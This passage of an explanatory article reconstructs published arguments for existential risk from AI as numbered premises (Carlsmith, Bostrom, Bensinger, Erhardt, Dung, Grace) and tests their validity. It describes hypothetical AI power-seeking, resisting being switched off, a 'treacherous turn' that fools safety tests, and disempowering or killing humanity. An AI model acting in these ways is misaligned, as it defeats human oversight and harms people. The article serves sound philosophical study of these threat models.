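# Arguments that AI poses an existential risk: how to reconstruct them and test their premises

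## What is the case for AI existential risk, and why restate it as premises?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will bring about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The phrase about potential, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose any real say over what happens to them. Much of the literature is about losing control in this way, with extinction as one possible form of that loss.

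The informal case often starts by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans have far more power over the future of chimpanzees than chimpanzees have over ours, and the usual explanation is that humans are better at planning, learning and communicating. If people build machines that are much better than humans at these things, and the machines pursue goals that conflict with ours, humans could end up in the chimpanzees' position. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls this comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many parts of the process that produces advanced AI.

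Two readers can debate an informal argument for AI existential risk for a long time without finding out what they disagree on. A reconstruction tries to prevent this by restating the argument as numbered premises and a conclusion, so that a critic can point to the claim that seems false.

### The main texts

Most of the argument comes from a handful of works. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracted the tendency. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized that idea and paired it with a thesis about intelligence and goals. He treated both at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a 2021 report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith restated what he took to be the core worry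 as six premises.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey article for philosophers, arrange the same material around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might succeed, why that would be catastrophic, and why anyone would build and deploy such systems. They separately discuss the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI capabilities will improve rapidly and recursively once AI systems can contribute to AI research. If true, this is one reason to expect systems powerful enough to be dangerous, but Carlsmith's argument does not require it. They conclude that the main questions remain unsettled. Opinion ranges from a small group who consider extinction the default outcome to writers who doubt that the risk deserves serious concern. Bales and colleagues advise reading the arguments as attempts to make their conclusions plausible,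 not as proofs.

### Premises, validity and soundness

In logic, an argument consists of a claim, called the conclusion, and the reasons for it, called premises. Suppose a traveller reasons that every train to the airport leaves from platform 4 and the 9.15 is a train to the airport, so the 9.15 leaves from platform 4. This argument is valid, meaning that if its premises are all true, its conclusion must be true too. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true. If the railway moved one early airport train to platform 7 last week, the premise about every train is false, so the argument is still valid but unsound.

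The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* points out that a flaw in an argument doesn't prove its conclusion false. Refuting an argument for AI existential risk removes one reason for believing in the risk. Showing that the risk is small requires a further argument, with its own premises.

People rarely state all their premises. The traveller would more likely say, "The 9.15 goes to the airport, so it's platform 4." This leaves out the claim about all airport trains, but the conclusion does not follow without that claim or something like it. A premise that an argument needs but its author does not state is called an implicit premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* recommends writing implicit premises out, because they need evaluating as much as the stated ones do.

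There is usually more than one way to fill the gap. The premise that every train in the country leaves from platform 4 would also make the traveller's argument valid, but that is a silly belief, and nothing suggests the traveller holds it. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity chooses the reading that makes the argument as credible as possible, which often means supplying the weakest premise that still connects the reasons to the conclusion. This helps the critic as much as the author, because refuting a silly version of an argument doesn't refute the sensible one.

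Few writers on AI risk think their conclusion is certain, but they can still present it with a valid argument. The uncertainty is then about the premises, and a reader can judge how likely each one is.

### Four ideas behind the argument

Bostrom (2014) defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in almost every domain of interest. "Intelligence" here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. It does not imply consciousness or wisdom, and Bales and colleagues suggest that "supercapability" would be a better word.

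An AI system is misaligned if it has goals, or behaves in ways, that its designers did not intend or that people would not want. Carlsmith uses a narrower notion, misaligned behaviour, which is unintended behaviour that arises from problems with the system's objectives. If a system built to make money on the stock market loses money through a bad forecast, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, because it pursued the right objective incompetently. Carlsmith compares this failure to an employee giving a poor presentation, and misaligned behaviour, which can be perfectly competent, to an employee stealing from the company.

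The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's example is a highly intelligent system whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis challenges the hope that a sufficiently clever machine would work out what is right and act on it. Bostrom argues that even if moral truths motivate every fully rational being, a system might be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. But the thesis only concerns which combinations are possible in principle. Carlsmith notes that intelligence and particular goals could still be strongly correlated in practice, so orthogonality alone gives no reason to expect dangerous goals.

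Instrumental convergence is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same means, because those means help with very many final goals. Survival is the standard example, since an agent can usually do more for its goals if it continues to exist. Bostrom adds that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals from changing, because its future self would otherwise work towards something else. Money, computing power and influence also help with most projects, so writers in this field often group these tendencies together as power-seeking.

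### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties, which he abbreviates to APS.

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
- Agentic planning: the system makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
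- Strategic awareness: those models are good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, counts as an agentic planner because it plans ahead, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself make a language model an agentic planner, because producing the text of a plan is different from choosing actions to reach an objective. A strategically aware planner could answer questions such as "What would happen if I had more computing power?" about as well as a person can, and would use the answers in its planning. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar below superintelligence, and accepted that some systems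 that meet it might pose little threat.

The six premises carry labels from Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critical paper that restates Carlsmith's argument before attacking it. In plain words, they claim that by 2070:

1. Possibility: it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
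3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-Seeking: some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and the effects will be large (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage in total).
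5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking will grow to the point where it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith means readers to judge each premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. Someone who thinks it very unlikely that anyone could build APS systems by 2070 has a reason to reject Possibility, but not yet Alignment Difficulty, which is about how hard alignment would be if people could build such systems and had strong incentives to do it. Carlsmith also attaches a probability to each premise, and those figures make sense only when read this way. Thorstad drops the condition and treats the six premises as free-standing claims.

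Several of the premises are broader or narrower than their labels suggest. "Incentives", for example, covers more than a desire for agentic systems as such. Carlsmith compares a market for tables in which the only affordable wood is flammable. Manufacturers then have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fireproof ones. Similarly, developers who want only useful software might end up with strategically aware planners because that is the cheapest way to build it, or because those abilities emerge as a by-product of training.

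Alignment Difficulty compares how hard it is to build aligned systems with how hard it is to build misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy. It could be false even if alignment is hard, if misaligned systems are equally hard to build or so visibly defective that nobody wants to deploy them. Disempowerment concerns the combined effect of many systems, so it does not require a single machine to take over the world. Catastrophe concerns a loss of power that nobody chose. Carlsmith leaves open that sharing power with AI systems might one day be right, if people choose it deliberately and understand what they are doing.

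The premises do not cover every route to disaster. Carlsmith points out that AI systems without all three APS properties might seek power in misaligned ways, and that someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. So if a premise is false, the risk is lower but not necessarily zero.

### What restatement is for

Carlsmith said he hoped to make debate more productive, and the philosopher David Chalmers has also asked for an explicit version of the argument. One benefit of explicit premises is that they distinguish critics who all reject the argument but might share no other opinion on the subject. Thorstad lists several ways of resisting Carlsmith's conclusion. An engineer may deny Possibility, arguing that systems capable of disempowering humanity are not technologically feasible by 2070. A philosopher may grant every technical claim but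 deny Catastrophe, perhaps because our artificial successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are.

Restating an argument as premises also exposes its missing steps. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that if a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it plays none when it is off, then it should try to stay on. Omohundro reports that a nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with this, while adults at some lectures have stood up red in the face to object. Writing out the argument makes both reactions understandable. The inference is simple, but it leads to resistance in practice only if further premises hold. The machine must be able to represent its own off switch, which AlphaGo could not, and do something about it, and nothing else it values, such as deference to its operators, may outweigh the chess.

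The word "should" hides another step. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that certain things would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence combines the two. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that money or power would be useful to an AI system does not show whether the system would have comparable scruples.

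A list of premises also makes it easier to notice equivocation, where a word changes its meaning during an argument. "Misaligned" is the obvious candidate. Thorstad imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The system is misaligned because its goals are not quite what people would want, and it would not be surprising if developers built many systems with faults that small. But showing that systems are misaligned in this mild sense does not show that they would be willing to disempower humanity, and an argument that relies on the second claim has to defend it separately. Numbering the premises does not prevent equivocation, and Carlsmith lists unclear concepts of agency and planning among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

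The premises need different kinds of evidence. The Incentives premise depends largely on whether collections of specialised systems, none of which plans strategically, can do the work people want done. Carlsmith wrote that he would take substantial comfort from learning that APS systems have no special usefulness, and engineering experience can provide direct evidence about that. Tests of how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations provide evidence about Alignment Difficulty. Catastrophe depends largely on what makes a future valuable, which laboratory results cannot establish.

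## How is an informal text turned into premises and a conclusion?

Informal texts contain examples, definitions and replies to critics as well as reasons, and someone reconstructing the argument has to separate the reasons from the rest. Reconstruction has seven steps.

1. Find the conclusion. Authors often state it several times at different strengths, so choose one statement and keep a note of the others.
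2. Collect the passages that the author offers in support of it, leaving aside illustrations and replies to objections.
3. Write each reason as one claim, in a sentence that someone could accept or deny by itself.
4. Add the implicit premises.
5. Fix the scope: which AI systems the argument is about, by what date, and how likely the outcome is supposed to be.
6. Check validity by trying to describe a situation in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false.
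7. Compare every line with the text, and mark the lines that the interpreter supplied.

The order is not strict, because an interpreter who finds a gap at step 6 usually goes back to the text to look for a premise missed at step 2.

### Bostrom's argument in six lines

Chapter 8 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is convenient to practise on because the central argument takes up little more than a page and Bostrom does not number its premises. The chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", and he answers this question at two strengths. He first outlines an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence. A page later he concludes that the outcome "could easily" be humanity's rapid extinction.

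The later conclusion is narrower because it covers only extinction. The word "default" also adds the condition that nobody makes a special effort to prevent the outcome. A bath left running floods the house by default, but most baths don't flood houses because people turn off the taps. Similarly, someone could accept that catastrophe is the default and still expect people to avoid it.

Bostrom gives his reasons between the two statements, under the headings "first", "second" and "third". Most of the rest of the chapter has other purposes. For example, his account of the treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it is too strong to stop, answers the objection that safety tests would reveal a dangerous system. It therefore belongs in a separate argument.

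The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), finds three premises in these pages. In a reconstruction written in 2014, the year the book came out, he had set out the whole argument in six lines. In paraphrase, with labels added, they are:

1. First Mover: the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over all other intelligences, which would put it in a position to shape the future of intelligent life from Earth.
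2. Orthogonality: almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so we cannot assume that a superintelligence would be benevolent.
3. Instrumental Convergence: a superintelligence is likely to adopt certain subgoals that help with many final goals, including open-ended acquisition of resources.
4. Interim conclusion, from lines 1 to 3: the first superintelligence may have the power to shape the future, could easily have final goals unlike ours, and would likely have reasons to acquire resources without limit.
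5. Resources: human beings consist of useful resources, and depend on many more to survive.
6. Conclusion, from lines 4 and 5: the first superintelligence could have the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for an agent to impose its preferences on the rest of the world. An interim conclusion follows from earlier lines of the argument and serves as a premise for later ones. Writing it out lets a critic see which half of the argument is wrong. Without the Resources premise, which looks too obvious to mention, nothing connects a machine's pursuit of matter and energy with harm to people.

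Some lines still contain more than one claim. First Mover combines the claims that the first superintelligence could outclass every other mind and that this would let it shape the future. Splitting it into two lines would let a critic accept the first claim but reject the second, perhaps because they expect slow experiments, scarce factories and uncooperative people to obstruct the superintelligence's plans.

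### Premises missing from the six lines

Danaher's conclusion is about what a superintelligence could have the power and reason to do, whereas Bostrom's is about what could happen. Getting from Danaher's conclusion to Bostrom's requires the implicit premise that the system might act on those reasons. A superintelligence might have a reason to use the resources that humans depend on but a stronger reason not to, just as Thorstad has a use for money but stronger reasons not to rob a bank.

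Testing the argument for validity shows that it needs another premise. According to First Mover, the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage, and by the interim conclusion, it could easily have goals unlike ours. It does not follow that it could have both at once, just as a train that could be early and could be late cannot be both. Suppose that only an exceptionally careful laboratory could get far enough ahead for its system to gain a decisive advantage, and that such laboratories always give their systems benign goals. A careless laboratory might still win a close race and build the first superintelligence, with strange goals, but rivals would then be near enough to contain it. All the premises could be true, yet the first superintelligence would never have both a decisive advantage and goals unlike ours.

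The missing premise is that the same AI could have both power and alien goals. Most readers will probably grant it, but it is worth stating separately because it raises the question of whether people skilled at building capable systems are also skilled at choosing those systems' goals. Bostrom remarks that a project would have to get a great many things right before it could fail in this catastrophic way.

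The scope of Instrumental Convergence also needs attention, because Bostrom restricts the premise's strongest form when he defends it in chapter 7. He argues that an agent with mature technology and no serious rivals would have a reason to keep expanding even if its goal concerned only one small region of space, since it could always use more matter and energy, for instance in computers and defences. But he adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't gather resources easily or that competes with others of similar power. So the claim about unlimited acquisition partly depends on First Mover, and someone who expects many AI systems of similar strength has a reason to doubt both premises.

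Danaher's six lines omit a claim that Bostrom makes in the text. Orthogonality is only about what is possible, but Bostrom also claims that it would be technically much easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. He infers from this that, without a special effort, the first superintelligence may well have some such simple goal. This is the main reason he gives in the passage for thinking that alien goals are more than a bare possibility, and it supports the word "easily" in his conclusion, a word that Danaher's lines keep.

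Bostrom also points out that humans might threaten the system's plans, which would give it a reason to act against them even if it had no use for their atoms. Danaher uses only the point about resources. Where Bostrom writes that the first superintelligence may shape the future, Danaher inserts "have the power" in square brackets, which weakens the claim. The brackets show readers that the words are his, as step 7 requires.

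### From "could" to "is likely to"

The hedges in Bostrom's premises limit what he can conclude. If a system may gain power and could easily have alien goals, it follows at most that the system could cause a catastrophe. Adding that it "would likely" have reasons to acquire resources does not change this, because one likely premise does not make the others likely. Similarly, a person with a lottery ticket could win, and lottery winners are likely to buy a house, but it does not follow that the ticket holder is likely to buy one.

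"Could" covers everything from a one-in-a-billion chance to a near certainty. Danaher complains of an "absurdly low modal standard" in the debate, meaning that writers give great weight to scenarios merely because they are possible. His main examples are the many forms of deception that Bostrom imagines. But he thinks the conclusion need not be that catastrophe is likely. He writes that an infinitesimal probability would not justify much concern, but 5 or 10 per cent might, given the stakes. So the conclusion of a reconstruction may fall between "could" and "is likely to", as long as the person reconstructing the argument states how probable the premises are supposed to make catastrophe.

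An argument that catastrophe is likely needs a stronger claim at each step.

| Step | Bostrom's claim in the passage | Claim needed for "is likely to" |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | None | People will probably build a superintelligence in the period under discussion |
| Power | The first one might gain a decisive strategic advantage | It probably will |
| Goals | It could easily have final goals unlike ours | It probably will, despite its developers' efforts |
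| Reasons | It would likely have reasons to acquire resources without limit | Those reasons will probably outweigh any reasons to leave humans what they need |
| Action | None | It will probably act on those reasons, and nobody will stop it |

The argument doesn't need the step about arrival if its conclusion is conditional, such as "if people build a superintelligence, extinction is likely". The stronger claims about power, goals and action are harder to leave out. To make the conclusion likely, the five claims also have to be likely in combination, not just individually. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent.

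Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the same argument with stronger premises and reaches a conclusion that does include "is likely to". In his version, a superintelligence already has the means to control any resources on Earth, whereas in Danaher's it could gain a decisive advantage. Another of Betz's premises is that all superintelligent systems, whatever their final goals, are likely to seek as many physical resources as possible. Bostrom makes that claim only about a very wide range of goals and, as chapter 7 shows, allows exceptions depending on circumstances.

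Even with these premises, the argument is not valid, because a superintelligence that gathered resources in order to help people would satisfy all of them without threatening anyone. A valid argument also needs the premise that the system will probably not care enough about human welfare. Betz's version of Orthogonality, that cognitive abilities are largely independent of final goals, leaves open which goals are likely. However, he presents this part of the argument as a map of which statements support which, and a statement can support another without guaranteeing it.

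Betz also adds a date, drawing on earlier chapters of the book for the claim that the creation of a superintelligence within this century is a serious possibility. A time limit can change what a premise means, and without one, two people may think they disagree about AI when they are picturing different centuries. *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on the philosopher Herman Cappelen and colleagues, discusses an argument with two premises, that AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues are considering the next few thousand years, so the commentary recommends reading the premises with that limit attached. It is much easier to believe that AI will become extremely powerful in the next three thousand years than in the next thirty.

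### Chalmers's request

Everything so far assumes that the author has an argument of roughly this form, but some people who expect catastrophe say they do not. In 2023 Chalmers asked on Twitter for a canonical source for the argument for "AGI ruin", preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, replied that people expect ruin because many separate pieces of evidence have raised their estimate of its probability, not because of a crisp deduction, and that different pieces matter most to different people.

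Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group long concerned with AI risk, nevertheless wrote out an argument, so that people could say which premises they wanted to examine. It concerns "STEM-level AGI", a system with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do. In shortened form, it runs:

1. Instrumental pressures: without breakthroughs in alignment, such systems will by strong default want to kill all humans if they can, provided they understand their situation and do not value human survival for its own sake.
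2. Value loading: without such breakthroughs, they will by strong default not value human survival for its own sake.
3. High early capabilities: without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will by strong default scale early systems up until they understand their situation and are able to kill all humans.
4. Conditional ruin: if premises 1 to 3 are true, and there will very likely be no breakthroughs before people invent STEM-level AGI, then early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.
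5. Inadequacy: there will very likely be no such breakthroughs in time.
6. Therefore, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.

"Early" usually means within five years of the technology's invention, so the argument has a time limit but no predicted date for the invention. It also makes stronger claims at several steps where Bostrom says only "could". Bensinger notes that AI systems have to share catastrophic instrumental goals, not just any instrumental goals. This means that for a wide variety of final goals, the best strategy includes killing everyone if doing so takes little enough effort and is reliable enough.

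The argument is valid, but largely because premise 4 amounts to saying that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. Anyone can make an argument valid by adding a premise of that kind, so the important question is whether the added premise is believable. Bensinger considers a critic who grants all three "strong defaults" but doubts that together they make ruin very likely. One reply he suggests is to define "strong default" as strong enough to make premise 4 true. But this makes premises 1 to 3 harder to establish, because each must meet the higher standard.

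Bensinger acknowledges that Inadequacy is stronger than the conclusion requires, because a breakthrough might occur and still not be enough to prevent catastrophe. He keeps the strong version because he weakly expects it to be true. But a critic could refute it by pointing to one real advance in alignment, even though ruin might be just as likely as before. One repair would be to describe the breakthrough without mentioning whether it prevents ruin, for example as a training method that reliably makes a system accept being shut down. This is better than changing "breakthrough" to "*sufficient* breakthrough" in all the premises. If "sufficient" means "enough to prevent ruin", it becomes nearly true by definition that ruin follows when no sufficient breakthrough occurs, and the argument then depends almost entirely on Inadequacy.

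*Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* (Erhardt, 2023) responded to the same exchange. Chalmers had been discussing his request with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and had complained that he found many relevant considerations but "no clear central chain of reasoning". Erhardt thought the two had partly talked past each other, because Chalmers was asking for a structure and Yudkowsky kept supplying considerations. Erhardt's version has sixteen lines, grouped into four arguments. The arguments use the idea of a utility function, which scores possible outcomes by how strongly an agent favours them.

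- Why alignment matters: a powerful AI will move the world significantly towards what its utility function favours. If we fail at alignment, that function will be hostile to human values, so the world will become more hostile to them too.
- Why failure is the default: most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, so an unreliable process for choosing one will most likely choose a hostile one. Developers will use gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers to improve its score, and this process is unreliable. So they will most likely give AI a hostile utility function.
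- Why most utility functions are hostile: satisfying a utility function usually takes resources, and resources are limited, so maximising one function leaves less for the others.
- Why gradient descent is unreliable: natural selection favoured genetic fitness, but humans ended up with various proxy goals instead of the goal of genetic fitness. Gradient descent is a similar process.

Erhardt warns that not all of these steps are deductively valid, and he notes that the comparison with natural selection may be an argument from analogy. He also does not state the final conclusion. Readers have to combine the first two arguments to infer that the world will most likely become significantly more hostile to human values, and then add a further premise to infer extinction.

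The second argument is meant to show that alien goals are likely, as Bostrom's passage needed, by describing how developers will produce those goals. But "unreliable" can describe a process that often misses its exact target or one whose results are random. An archer who usually misses the bullseye is unreliable, yet the arrows land near the target much more often than they would if somebody scattered them over the county. The fact that most possible utility functions are hostile makes a hostile result likely only if training is more like scattering arrows than like missing a bullseye. The comparison with natural selection supports the milder reading, because proxy goals, such as a taste for sweet food, used to correlate with fitness.

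A defender can reply that near misses are also dangerous when a very powerful system pursues them. That may be true, but it needs its own argument. The point about limited resources shows only that agents with different utility functions compete to some extent, and such competition can be harmless, as when two people with slightly different tastes in music share a stereo.

### What a reconstruction can do for a cumulative case

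Bensinger's objection identifies a real difference between deductions and cumulative cases. A deduction gives no support to its conclusion if one necessary premise is false, whereas a cumulative case loses only some of its strength when one piece of evidence fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns three independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each one triples the odds, which brings them to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If one piece of evidence turns out to be mistaken, the probability falls to 50 per cent, which is still five times the starting probability.

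However, the many pieces of evidence usually support different parts of the same story. In Bensinger's version, AI systems kill everyone because they are able to, have reasons to, and do not value human survival enough to refrain. If it turned out that no early system could kill everyone, any amount of evidence about AI goals would do little to support the conclusion that AI will kill everyone. So the evidence for each premise can be cumulative even though the conclusion depends on every premise. A reconstruction shows which premise each piece of evidence supports, as Bensinger's post does by listing supporting arguments under each one.

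A reconstruction also helps people notice when they have counted the same evidence twice. Bensinger says that many of his supporting arguments bear on more than one premise, so their placement is somewhat arbitrary. One is the claim that human values are complex and fragile. He uses it to argue that developers could not give an early AI system all our values, and that they would struggle to give it even the few it needs to be safe. If human values turned out to be easy to teach, both arguments would be weaker. In the invented example, if two of the three facts were the same fact in different words, the probability should have been 50 per cent from the start.

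The comments under Bensinger's post suggest that the numbering helped readers separate their objections. One reader objected to premise 1, arguing that a system indifferent to humans would want to kill them only if it was confident of replacing all the human work that keeps it running. The same reader complained that premise 3 combines two very different abilities, understanding one's situation and being able to kill everyone. Another rejected the claim that superior thinking alone could give a system a decisive technological lead, arguing that progress also depends on experiments. A third asked which humans the definition of STEM-level AGI referred to, and the tentative answer was the top 5 per cent of Americans with doctorates in science and engineering.

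Refuting a reconstruction of a cumulative case does not refute the whole case, because someone may believe the conclusion because of evidence that the reconstruction leaves out. One version also won't represent everyone. Bensinger presented his version as a personal attempt that his colleagues at MIRI had not endorsed. Seven months later, Barnett (2023), in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, was still looking for a statement of the case to answer. "EA" refers to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Barnett disagreed with many parts of the standard argument but did not know which disagreements other people would think most important. A critic can answer one named author's version at a time and say which other versions contain the same premise.

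## How do the published reconstructions differ, and are they valid?

Carlsmith's six-premise argument is one of several published reconstructions, which differ in what they try to prove and how they divide the argument. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use two premises, one about humans losing control of superintelligent AI and one about the goals such an AI could have. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), condenses many conversations and some reading into three claims so that she can look for holes in them. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, uses five premises to give critics a clear target, which he thinks they have lacked. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, use two premises.

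| Reconstruction | Premises | Conclusion | Time limit | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Cannon | 2 | Superintelligent AI poses an existential risk | None | Deductive |
| Cappelen and colleagues | 2 | AI systems will destroy humanity | None stated, but they have thousands of years in mind | Deductive, with probabilities added afterwards |
| Grace | 3 | If people build superhuman AI, the future will very likely be bad | None | Probabilistic |
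| Dung | 5 | AI will permanently disempower humanity | 2100 | Deductive, with probabilities left to the reader |
| Carlsmith | 6 | Misaligned, power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe | 2070 | Probabilistic |

The reconstructions differ in their number of premises mostly because some authors put more into a single premise. The second premise in *AI Survival Stories* is that if AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. An engineer who thinks alignment is easy and a general who thinks armed forces would defeat any hostile AI both reject this premise, for unrelated reasons. In Carlsmith's version, the engineer rejects Alignment Difficulty and the general rejects Disempowerment. *AI Survival Stories* instead separates such critics by classifying the ways humanity might survive.

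Their two premises make a valid argument of the form "A; if A, then B; therefore B", as long as A means the same thing both times. Here A is the claim that AI systems will become extremely powerful. If "extremely powerful" meant "better than any scientist at research" in the first premise and "able to defeat every army" in the second, the conclusion would not follow.

Each version's time limit determines what evidence could count against it. A delay of a hundred years in AI progress would falsify Carlsmith's Possibility premise and probably Dung's first premise. It would matter little to Cappelen and colleagues, who consider a timescale of thousands of years.

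### Dung's five premises

Dung's argument repeats the "if A, then B" step four times. Shortened, it runs:

1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, someone will build it by 2100.
3. If someone builds such AI by 2100, someone will build misaligned AI with the same capability by 2100.
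4. If someone builds misaligned AI with that capability by 2100, some AI of this kind will try to disempower humanity.
5. If some AI of this kind tries, it will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.
6. Therefore, AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

Each premise after the first starts where the previous one ended, so the argument is valid. Dung defines an AI as capable of disempowering humanity when it would succeed if it tried. In the same sense, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating Dung at chess, even though he might choose to lose. This definition makes premise 5 almost certain to be true, since it could be false only if an AI made its attempt before 2100 and succeeded afterwards. But it also makes premise 1 more demanding, because a system with a one-in-ten chance of success does not count as capable.

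Dung's case for premise 1 relies mainly on trends. He thinks a system could be capable of disempowering humanity if it outperformed people in some areas that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy. Such a system would never tire, and the computers that trained it could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. He expects such systems by 2100 because language models have kept improving as developers have increased their size, training data and computing power. He also cites a projection that the computing power available for the largest training runs will grow about ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100. He grants that a nuclear war or similar disaster could stop this progress.

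Dung supports premise 2 by arguing that companies and armies have strong incentives to build the most powerful AI they can, even if nobody sets out to build something that could disempower humanity. New algorithms are hard to keep secret and computers get cheaper, so he expects many governments, companies and eventually small groups to become able to build what only a few laboratories can build at first. One reckless group would be enough to make the premise true. One objection is that treaties have restrained the use of nuclear weapons. Dung replies that a ban on powerful AI would be harder to enforce, because nuclear weapons require large projects that are easy to monitor and contribute little to economic growth.

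For premise 3, Dung counts a system as misaligned if it does not try to do what its designers want. He argues that designers will struggle to specify everything people care about and to ensure that a system keeps pursuing the right goals in unfamiliar situations. Developers now correct such faults by trial and error, but they could not do so after a system had disempowered them.

Premise 3 also requires the faulty system to be capable of disempowering humanity, and by Dung's definition it is not capable if other AI systems would stop it. Dung thinks the hope that aligned AI will hold misaligned AI in check depends on too many optimistic assumptions, such as that the first developers to build sufficiently powerful AI will be responsible. But the possibility that other AI systems would stop a misaligned one complicates his appeal to the number of builders. If many groups can build powerful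 AI, one of them is more likely to build a misaligned system, but that system will also have more rivals to overcome.

The argument needs premise 4 because a misaligned system might be harmless, like the system that overvalues green tea. Dung relies on instrumental convergence. He argues that a system that optimises for a goal will try to disempower humanity if it believes that it can, that doing so would help achieve the goal, and that the drawbacks would be small compared with the benefit. He admits that human motives are messier than this, and that an AI with equally messy motives might have some quirk that stops it from trying. He replies that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, seems to give the system a clear final goal, but adds that there is significant uncertainty about how such systems will think.

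The word "disempowerment" appears in every line of Dung's argument, and he agreed with a commenter that he could have explained it more clearly. He defines it as a condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future, and he thinks extinction is its most likely form. If the word also covers a world in which people have happily left most decisions to machines, Premise 1 is easier to accept, but the conclusion is less alarming. Inferring an existential catastrophe also requires something like Carlsmith's final premise.

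### Why the premises give a lower bound

Dung states his conclusion without hedging, but he does not expect readers to be certain of it. He suggests that they estimate the probability that all the premises are true, which he calls a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion.

Because the argument is valid, AI disempowers humanity in every situation where all five premises are true. The probability of that outcome must therefore be at least as high as the probability that all the premises are true. It can be higher, because the outcome might also occur when a premise is false. For example, terrorists might deliberately build an AI that tries to destroy humanity. That AI would not be misaligned in Dung's sense, since it would be doing what its designers wanted, so AI could disempower humanity even if premise 3 were false.

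As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks premise 1 has an 80 per cent chance of being true, each of the next three has an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones are true, and premise 5 is certain. The chance that all five are true is then about 41 per cent. If the reader also thinks that AI would disempower humanity in a tenth of the cases where at least one premise is false, the probability of the conclusion rises to about 47 per cent.

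The bound is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. Someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that all the premises are true learns only that the conclusion is at least 1 per cent likely, which few sceptics would deny.

### Grace's basic case

Grace's three claims are about superhuman AI, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. She lists reasons for each claim.

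1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, and training may produce it even when developers do not intend it. There are also "coherence arguments", according to which a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, and so to become more strongly goal-directed.
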